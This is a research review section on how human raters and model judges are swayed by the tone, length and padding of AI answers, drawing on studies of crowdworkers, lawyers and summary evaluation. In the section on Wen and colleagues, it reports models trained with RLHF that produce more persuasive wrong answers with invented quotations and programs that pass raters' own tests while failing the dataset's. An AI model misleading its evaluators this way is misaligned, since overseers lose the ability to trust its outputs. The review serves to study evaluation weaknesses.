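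Three separate groups of crowdworkers then judged the 1,500 outputs. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked each of seven kinds of error as present or absent, including factual mistakes and misstatements of the request. The third rated how assertive and how complex the language was, and their ratings confirmed that the prompts had worked.

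A model that tries to sound authoritative may also make more mistakes, in which case raters would be right to treat its answers differently. To allow for this, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves and used their marks to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
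|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in cautious text and the fewest in assertive text, while the researchers found the opposite. For every 100 faulty outputs the researchers found, the crowdworkers marked about 57 in the cautious version, 21 in the baseline and 9 in the assertive version. Some of these marks may have been false alarms, so the crowdworkers may have caught even fewer of the real errors. They also marked fewer misstatements of the request than the researchers did, with rates lower by 6 percentage points for cautious text, 10 for the baseline and 17 for assertive text. Complexity had less effect on the crowdworkers, who marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in the simple and complex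 versions, although the researchers found fewer in the complex one.

The evidence that assertive text really contained more errors than the baseline is weak. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly over five versions, each of the researchers' own rates is based on about 60 outputs, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. The checkers also knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is harder to explain away. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so accurate raters should have marked fewer errors in them, not more.

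Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall quality scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, because good answers may tend to sound assertive. Besides changing the tone, the cautious prompt raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing to answer a reasonable question is a real fault.

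The instructions in this experiment told raters who marked errors to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But raters earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent less than three minutes on a pair, including considering seven kinds of error in each output and giving an overall score. That left little time to look anything up, and raters have less reason to check an output when it sounds confident.

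A rater's general impression of an answer can affect even narrow yes-or-no judgments. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt and raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently, once raters decided that an answer was bad, they were more likely to find specific faults in it.

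The same experiment suggests that factual errors count for little in a single overall score. A regression of one group's quality scores on another group's error marks gave refusals the largest weight and factual errors a much smaller one. But the error marks came from crowdworkers, who miss many errors, so the regression cannot show how people would weigh a factual error they had noticed.

### The second answer on the screen

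Hosking and colleagues' raters saw two outputs at a time, from different models, and rated each one. The researchers chose this layout because earlier work on the RankME method had found the best agreement when raters saw several outputs together and gave absolute ratings. Because the outputs were scored side by side, the experiment can't show how raters would have scored them in isolation. An assertive answer may have gained from appearing next to a hesitant one. Some raters who would otherwise have accepted what they read may also have checked Wikipedia because the two answers disagreed. Either effect could have changed the gap in ratings between cautious and assertive text.

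The paper's appendix describes another influence on the ratings. The people who marked errors also gave an overall quality score, and these scores correlated with almost every type of error more strongly than did scores from a group that never saw the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that a checklist changes what raters consider afterwards. That may well be right, but having the same person give both the marks and the score may also contribute, since a rater who disliked an answer could have marked it down twice.

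The appendix also plots quality against length. Scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones. However, the experiment did not manipulate length, and a longer product description or set of instructions may be more complete.

### Length when raters see one answer

The best evidence on ratings of single answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some judged answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others judged short answers to trivia questions. The researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only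 50% to 63% of the time.

The main experiment on presentation, with 179 participants, varied the model's stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The version with no explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had about 9. No participant saw the same question twice. The researchers fixed the model's answer to each question before they varied the explanation, so the answer's correctness was the same in every version. This satisfies the condition from the first section that a rewrite must leave the criterion unchanged.

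Participants gave the highest probabilities to answers with long explanations, lower ones to answers with short explanations, and the lowest to answers with none. Longer explanations raised their confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, and did not help them tell the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A rater who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect rater scores 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

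The wording of the model's confidence also had a strong effect, in the expected direction. Relying on that wording can be reasonable. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, but their ordinary explanations did not convey this. Steyvers and colleagues analysed only those ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "not sure" went with a low probability and "sure" with a high one. In this subset, participants told right from wrong better than participants who had read the ordinary explanations. A confident tone is useful information, and not just presentation, only if it varies with correctness. Raters cannot tell from one answer whether it does.

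These participants had little means of checking the answers. The trivia group was told not to look them up. The multiple-choice group gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, their answers were correct in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not measurably better at judging the model's answers on it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of length when raters have almost nothing else to judge by, which is a severe test but a realistic one for crowdworkers who label specialist answers.

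A trial with human-written text suggests that length can influence people who know the field. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) studied evaluations of peer reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They took ten reviews of 200 to 300 words and padded them to between 600 and 850 words by repeating instructions and copying in the papers' abstracts. Evaluators randomly received either original or padded reviews and rated their overall quality on a 7-point scale. Steyvers and colleagues cite the result as another case of length bias, in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative although the information was the same.

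Lack of knowledge can't fully explain length bias in absolute scores. Raters can notice a copied abstract without knowing the right answer to a technical question, and padding should, if anything, lower a review's quality because it wastes the reader's time. Some raters probably don't read closely enough to find out what the extra words contain.

### Verdicts of right and wrong

Asking raters to score overall quality encourages them to reward style, so one possible remedy is to ask only whether the answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and gave raters something to check the answers against. They compared answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, described in the first section), without telling raters which was which.

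One task used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Raters saw the passage, the question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could check the argument against the passage, but the passage was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they had to search for the relevant part. The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. On both tasks, they reported their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

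The most relevant result is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

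Raters put at least as much effort into checking answers after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and with programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The model's arguments for a wrong answer had often wandered or contradicted themselves before training, but afterward they were consistent and came with selected or invented quotations that raters found convincing. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier version was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and often failed the first test a rater tried.

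Some of these changes go beyond features of presentation such as tone or length. An invented quotation, for example, is a false claim that a rater with enough time could check against the passage. But every answer in the calculation was wrong, so none of the changes brought an answer closer to meeting the criterion, and a perfect rater would have rejected every answer before and after training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how the models were trained. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the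 problem descriptions cut off. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text in one of the passage settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it has much less effect on the finding about raters. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and the raters had access to the full passage regardless of what the model had seen. The false approval rates still show how often experienced, paid people approved wrong answers that had become more persuasive. They are not a reliable guide to typical rates, because the faulty set-up probably produced unusually persuasive wrong answers.

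On the passage task, raters saw both possible answers but an argument for only one, so they were also not judging that answer purely in isolation. In the bus question, this would be like seeing "15" with a full explanation and being told that the alternative was "38". Raters still accepted more wrong answers when the arguments improved, even though they knew there was an alternative.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an answer from GPT-5 that set out its reasoning and ended in a yes or no. They asked participants only whether each answer was correct. In seven of the 15, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch without outside knowledge or a long search. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in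 short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

The study is too small to establish that medium length is best. The 95% intervals for the detection rate are 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. Each length also had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, and the researchers did not vary the length of the same answer, so the errors in the medium answers may just have been easier to see. The low detection rates overall are more informative. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end", but even the best group missed nearly half of the errors, although everything they needed was on the page.

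### Why asking about correctness is not enough

The model from the previous section shows what a pass-fail question changes and what it leaves alone. A rater $i$ who gives a verdict on answer $j$ approves it when the impression it makes exceeds some threshold $t$:

$$c_j + g_j + l_i + e_{ij} > t.$$

Asking a rater only about correctness is an instruction to disregard the effect of presentation, $g_j$, but it can't increase the correctness that the rater notices, $c_j$. A rater who hasn't done the sum in the bus question still has to say whether "15" is correct, and can only go by how complete and certain the answer sounds.

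If impressions follow a normal curve, the rise in false approvals from 41.0% to 65.1% means that the wrong answers moved up about 0.6 standard deviations relative to the threshold. For programs the shift is about 0.5. The verdicts alone can't show whether $g_j$ rose because the arguments were more convincing or $c_j$ rose because the mistakes were better hidden. Wen and colleagues' examples suggest that both happened.

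Telling raters to be stricter raises their threshold for approval, which reduces false approvals but doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59. If the impressions of right and wrong answers have normal curves of equal width, raters with that AUC who approve 70% of right answers will also approve 58% of wrong ones. If they become strict enough to approve only 20% of wrong answers, they will approve only 30% of right ones.

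Paying raters more for correct judgments doesn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgment on the passage task and $1.50 for each wrong one. They had also trained the raters on practice items and dismissed those who did badly or agreed blindly with the model. The remaining raters used their full three minutes, but that was not enough time to read the passage.

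## People who scored and compared the same answers

Researchers need both comparisons and scores of the same answers to find out whether presentation sways people more when they compare than when they score. Two studies have collected both in detail, one from crowdworkers judging answers to everyday requests and the other from practising lawyers judging legal work.

### Crowdworkers' scores and choices

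Bansal and colleagues hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen compared the two answers in each pair and could press a third button labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Four people judged each item. The researchers combined the judgments of three of the four, converted the scores into preferences, and counted how often the two formats gave the same result.

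| Share of the 500 pairs | Choices: tie | Choices: answer 1 | Choices: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| **Scores: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| **Scores: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| **Total** | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for 59.4%. (These figures follow the paper's tables. Its introduction swaps the 59.4% with the 58% for an AI model.) Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem, but most of the disagreement was mild. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and it was the same winner about 66% of the time.

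Some of the ties probably come from the conversion. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they averaged three people's scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, an answer with scores of 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one scored 5, 5 and 5, even if everyone who compared the two preferred the first.

It also matters how often people disagree when the format stays the same. For choices, the researchers checked the fourth person's answer against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. That looks much better than 40.6%, but the scoring rule is different. The 62.7% includes half a point whenever only one of the two labels is a tie, and the 40.6% does not. By the more generous rule, the table gives

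$$40.6\% + 0.5 \times 45.0\% = 63.1\%.$$

Changing the format caused about as much disagreement as asking another person to make the same comparison. This is imperfect evidence that format has no effect, because the 63.1% is the agreement between two labels that each combine three people's judgments. Combined labels should be steadier than one person's choice, so without a format effect they should agree somewhat more often than 62.7%.

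Neither figure is impressive. Labels assigned at random, with the same totals as in the table, would reach 56% by the generous rule, and Cohen's kappa for the table is only about 0.11, where 0 is chance level. The scores were also noisy, with one person's score differing by an average of 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others. In pairs where the formats gave opposite winners, the two answers' scores were only 1.28 points apart, compared with 1.58 where the formats gave the same winner. The people who made comparisons also disagreed more with one another on the pairs with opposite winners. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from pairs that were close in quality.

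Bansal and colleagues also collected side-by-side scores, which help test whether the second answer or the act of choosing makes the difference. When converted into preferences, these scores disagreed with the separately collected scores in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same as the 59.4% disagreement between separate scores and choices. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers. But the similar rates don't establish that seeing a second answer accounts for all the disagreement, because the researchers don't report how often a fresh set of separate scores would have disagreed with the first. Given how noisy the scores were, that rate could be high. It is also unclear from their description whether people or an AI model gave the side-by-side scores.

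### Length and density in the crowdworkers' judgments

Raters showed no preference for longer answers in either format. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Answers scored 2 averaged 45.4 words and those scored 7 averaged 48.3, with no steady rise in between.

This is weak evidence that people ignore length. Bansal and colleagues capped the answers at 128 tokens, so few could be much longer than the rest. Some answers broke off mid-sentence, and raters complained about it. Long answers were therefore more likely to have an obvious fault, which could have offset a preference for length. The researchers warn against concluding that people in general don't prefer longer answers.

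The paper also contradicts itself about density. The abstract says that people gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing. The main example in the body shows the reverse. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that mentioned PersonX and PersonY only once each. The first answer was short and only partly followed the instruction. The second, a rambling story about peeling an orange, broke nearly every rule. The first answer's average score was 4 and the story's was 2, yet two of the three people who compared them preferred the story. One explained that the first answer was "kind of boring in comparison".

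Another printed example shows the same pattern. The question was what the video game *Age of Empires* is. One answer summarised the background text, and the other copied it until the length cap cut it off. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy, describing it as more complete, informative or in-depth. But the summary got a slightly higher average score, 5 against 4, and one person who scored the copy noticed that it "simply copies the input".

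Both cases fit the earlier prediction that seeing a second answer makes differences in quantity stand out. But the researchers chose which cases to print from only 50 instructions for which people explained their judgments, so these two can't establish a general effect in either direction.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Bansal and colleagues used to label data for training reward models, was no more consistent. Its scores and choices agreed on 42.0% of about 42,000 pairs. Ties were even more common, at 57.4% of pairs for scores and 47.1% for choices. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped, which means many of the ties in its choices reflect the order of the answers rather than a judgment that they were equally good. When both formats gave a winner, they agreed 62% of the time. GPT-4 did somewhat better, with its scores and choices agreeing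 on 50% of all pairs.

### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers comparing

Bansal and colleagues had no independent standard of quality, so they could show that the formats disagreed but not which one was right. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one by building differences in quality into the answers. They used 30 legal tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting questions for a client interview and revising an indemnification clause.

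For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three levels, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text. They prompted it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4, instructed not to reward verbosity by itself, also compared answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. Other ways of creating the levels gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted comparisons that weren't too easy.

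The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of 10 years' experience. Each alternated between rubric scoring and pairwise comparison from one task to the next, starting with a randomly chosen format. On a rubric task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer had to pick one answer from each of the three possible pairs. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. Answers gained points for structure, style and substance, and lost points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Because the same people used both formats, differences between two groups of raters can't explain the results, though they might in the crowdworker study.

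| | Comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

On both measures, comparison recovered the intended order better than scoring did. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage is 0.494 to 1.021 in rank correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points in individual judgments.

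The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for any one judgment. Yang and colleagues calculated them after pooling all the lawyers' judgments on each task, with an average of 17 comparisons between each pair of levels. If every lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. The correlation can therefore be 0.908 even if individual lawyers pick the lower level in one comparison out of three. As the first section explained, pooling strengthens any shared tendency, whether it comes from recognising good legal work or from liking long documents.

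Yang and colleagues tested some possible explanations for the rubrics' poor result. The scores weren't bunched at the top of the scale, and removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. But the individual items hardly separated the levels. Excellent and intermediate answers got the same points on an item 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. If an item gives points for mentioning a certain clause, a memo that analyses the clause better gets no extra points for it. In five rubrics that the researchers examined more closely, 80% of the items related to the six qualities in the prompt, but mostly to completeness.

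Surprisingly, lawyers with 20 years or more in practice chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. With rubrics, the figures were 50.6% and 55.5%. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the senior lawyers were worse at recognising quality or they valued something other than what the prompt had produced, such as brevity.

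Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI models as judges. Like the human raters, all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level 89.0% of the time in comparisons and 46.5% of the time with rubrics. As in the human study, the main difficulty is that the better answers were nearly always longer.

### The length check

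The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, so someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. An excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one and 1.38 times as long as a good one.

The lawyers didn't do that, since they chose the shorter answer about a third of the time. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the difference in length. Lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps, at most 337 words. The figures for the next two quarters were 67.1% and 70.7%, and the quarter with the largest gaps, at least 962 words, had 65.7%. These results don't rule out a length preference, because a lawyer might notice which document is longer and care little about the exact difference.

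To test this directly, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the lower-level one with the same quality prompt and a new word count. If $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the original lengths of the excellent and lower-level answers, the target was

$$T = 2w_E - w_B.$$

An excellent answer of 2,000 words that had been paired with an intermediate one of 1,000 was now paired with an intermediate one of about 3,000, which reversed the difference in length but kept its size. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

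| | Pairs | Excellent answer wins, originally | Excellent answer wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answers should have kept winning about 70.3% of the time if length had no effect, or 29.7% if only length had an effect. Their actual win rate was between the two but below half, so lawyers more often preferred the lower-level answer once it was longer.

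Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ for everything else. They assume that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = (0.703 - 0.437)/2 = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. The original lead over chance was 20.3 points, so length is associated with about 66% of it and other differences with about 34%. With length balanced, the model predicts that the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time.

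### Whether length accounts for the gap between formats

Across all 1,530 comparisons, the win rate was 16.9 points above chance. Applying this split keeps only 34.4% of that lead, or 5.8 points, which gives a win rate of 55.8%. The rubrics reached 54.2%, so nearly all of comparison's advantage over them seems to disappear.

That calculation is unreliable because it takes a share estimated from 12 lawyers, who judged only pairs with an excellent answer, and applies it to all 51 lawyers and all pairs. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%, which would put the corrected win rate anywhere from 51.0%, below the rubric figure, to 59.5%, well above it.

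A more serious problem is that only the comparisons were corrected for length. Yang and colleagues did not have lawyers use the rubrics on the lengthened answers, so nobody knows how much of the rubrics' own 4.2-point lead came from length. It could be a lot, because many rubric items reward completeness and a longer answer is more likely to mention the required points. If length accounted for the same share as in comparisons, the corrected rubric figure would be 51.4%, which is 4.4 points below the comparison figure. If length accounted for the rubrics' entire lead, the gap would be 5.8 points. But length could also lower an answer's rubric score, because a longer answer gives raters more to deduct points for. Correcting for length would then raise the rubric figure, perhaps above the comparison figure.

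On these estimates, comparison's advantage shrinks from 12.7 points to about 2 to 6, unless length counts against an answer on the rubrics. The length check is good evidence that the original gap overstates how much better lawyers judge substance when they compare, but it doesn't show that the two formats are equally good.

A preference for length may not have been a mistake in this study. As defined in the first section, a presentation feature makes no difference to the criterion. Length doesn't clearly qualify here, because the prompt called for completeness, depth and nuance, which all take words. For example, covering an exception makes a memo longer, but the client may need to know about it.

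The reversal doesn't separate these possibilities either, because the model had to write new text to reach the target. The intermediate answer, for example, grew from 1,000 words to 3,000. If the added words raised relevant points, the answer improved, lawyers were right to prefer it more often, and the estimate of $L$ includes some real improvement. If the added words were padding, the answer got worse, and $L$ understates how strongly lawyers favour length. Rubric scores for the lengthened answers would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

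Yang and colleagues could predict the lawyers' choices with an AUC of 0.67 (0.5 is chance) from differences in surface features such as word count, sentence length, reading difficulty and number of headings. The choices therefore followed visible features to some extent, but here too we can't tell whether the lawyers reacted to the features or to the substance that came with them.

### Constructed quality is not correctness

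The intended order in *JudgmentBench* reflects the instructions given to a model, not a verified order of correctness. None of the six qualities is legal accuracy, so an answer can be deep, nuanced and decisive but still wrong. The closest is "precision", which the prompt defines as close attention to the exact wording of a document.

One result suggests that the two orders may even conflict. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate answers, 2.3 from good ones and 3.0 from excellent ones. The rubrics deduct points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material, and longer answers have more room for these. These are a model's judgments, and deductions had little effect on the order in the lawyers' own scores. Still, a lawyer who preferred an intermediate answer because the excellent one contained an error would be counted as choosing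 wrongly.

The study also used a particular kind of absolute scoring, a rubric, with which lawyers can reward only what the items mention. A Likert rating from 1 to 7 would let them consider strategy, persuasiveness or anything else, including length. It might recover the intended order much better than the rubrics did, but might also be as sensitive to length as comparison was. The results therefore don't show that comparing answers is better than giving each an overall score. The two conditions differed in whether lawyers saw one answer or two, whether they chose or scored, and whether they judged the whole answer or a list of items. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

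Lawyers took less than half as long per judgment when comparing answers as when scoring them, which saves money when they charge by the hour. But a lawyer who decides between two long documents in under two minutes may have read neither closely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

### Agreement about facts

Two studies of machine-written summaries come closer to using a single factual criterion or an ordinary rating scale, but they measure reliability instead of accuracy. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), Tang, Fabbri and colleagues asked crowdworkers how faithful summaries of news articles were to the originals. Some raters gave each summary a score from 1 to 5. Others picked the most and least faithful of four summaries of an article, a method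 called best-worst scaling. Both groups got all four summaries of an article in the same batch, so the formats differed mainly in the type of response.

The researchers used 100 articles from each of two collections. For each collection, they split the raters into two groups and correlated the groups' results for the four summarising systems. A correlation of 1 means the groups agreed perfectly about how the systems compare.

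| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Best-worst choices |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| XSum | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Choosing between summaries was far more reliable than scoring them on CNN/DailyMail and about as reliable on XSum. The CNN/DailyMail summaries contained few factual errors, and many got a 4 or a 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that choosing forced raters to distinguish between summaries they would otherwise have scored the same. The XSum summaries varied more, and raters could separate them well enough with scores.

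That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the choices were more accurate. If four summaries are all faithful to the article, raters may choose by fluency or detail, and their choices would be reliable if they shared that habit. Tang and colleagues did not check the judgments against verified errors, so their data can't show whether raters judged accuracy better or shared a taste in style.

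*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), by Steen and Markert, shows that a forced order can also add noise. Ranking was more reliable than Likert ratings for judging the coherence of summaries, but not for judging repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and received the top score of 7, and the researchers suspect that ranking them without ties was partly arbitrary. So when most items meet a criterion equally well, forcing raters to choose between them may produce either a consistent preference or random noise.

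Tang and colleagues asked 43 of their workers, without warning, to repeat earlier judgments a week later. On the 5-point scale, the same person's score for the same summary changed by 0.92 on average. Anyone who finds that scores and choices disagree has to allow for this, because many scores would have changed even if the same person had just scored the summary again.

### The missing test on answers of known correctness

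The most direct experiment would randomly assign people to compare or score AI answers whose correctness is already known, then count the errors in each format. A limited search of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no such experiment. One may well exist, for example in psychology or medical journals or among the many papers from 2025 and 2026.

Studies that collect both ratings and comparisons often lack known correct answers to check them against. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of healthcare chatbots, had people rate single responses and compare pairs. For accuracy, raters said whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct, based on their general knowledge. When comparing pairs, they were asked only which response was better. If the results differed, readers couldn't tell whether the format or the question was responsible, or which labels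 were closer to the medical facts.

The experiments by Shah and colleagues come closest to a direct test. People who compared items made fewer errors than people who scored them, and comparisons still gave more accurate rankings when the researchers combined the responses of five people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true order and 0 is chance, rankings of the distances between cities reached 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with numerical estimates. For spelling mistakes, the figures were 0.28 and 0.13.

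However, items such as distances between cities have no confident tone or padding to mislead raters. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) later reanalysed the same data, comparing direct choices with choices derived from scores. The evidence that they differed was stronger for the more subjective tasks, which were guessing ages from photographs, rating search results and rating advertising taglines. The last two have no true answer, so for them the difference doesn't show which format was better.

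When correctness is easy to check, the format may hardly matter. One example in Bansal and colleagues' paper asks who has scored the most goals for Manchester United. One answer named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, and the other a "Sir Ralph Chapman", with 414. All three people who compared the answers picked Rooney, and one mentioned checking Google. The people who scored the answers separately gave the Rooney answer an average of 7 and the Chapman answer a 1. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier prediction that a second answer adds little for someone who can judge the first.

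The useful cases would be harder ones, where checking takes effort and the wrong answer sounds good. An experiment could take pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and prepare a plain and a padded version of each incorrect answer with the same claims. Random assignment to scoring or comparing would then show which format is more accurate and which one padding affects more. If raters are right 60% of the time in one format and 65% in the other, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,470 independently judged pairs in each format, close to the number of comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. Detecting that padding lowers accuracy by 5 points more in one format than in the other takes about four times as many judgments in total.

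## Experiments with model judges

Model judges allow experiments that are hard to run with people. A model can score an answer in one prompt and compare it with a rival in another, without remembering the first. Researchers can then add a presentation feature and repeat both tests. Absolute scoring mostly does better when someone has made the worse answer more attractive, while pairwise comparison mostly does better otherwise.

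### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of three styles and asked the judge again. Assertive rewrites sound authoritative and leave no room for doubt, and flattering ones are exceptionally polite and supportive. Prolix ones use dense academic language, which makes them wordier and harder to read. The prolix answer to the bus question begins "Upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated". The researchers told o3-mini not to change any facts or numbers, or correct any mistakes.

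The judges were four open-weight models, so the researchers could read the probability each judge gave to every possible verdict. In comparisons, the judge received every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In absolute scoring, it gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 in a separate prompt. The table shows the flip rates, averaged over the three styles.

| Judge (size in billions of parameters) | Comparison | Scoring |
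|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The large judges did no better than the small ones. Flip rates also varied little by style, averaging 34.9% to 35.5% for comparison and 9.0% to 9.7% for scoring. This doesn't fit the earlier prediction that comparison should add less to the effect of tone than to that of length. But the prolix rewrites changed vocabulary as well as length, so they are an imperfect test of that prediction.

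Some of these flips might have happened without any added style. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. Tripathi and colleagues avoided most of this variation by using the judge's probabilities instead of sampling a verdict. But a rewrite changes an answer's wording as well as its tone, and they report no flip rate for a neutral paraphrase, so it is unclear how much of the 35% is due to style.

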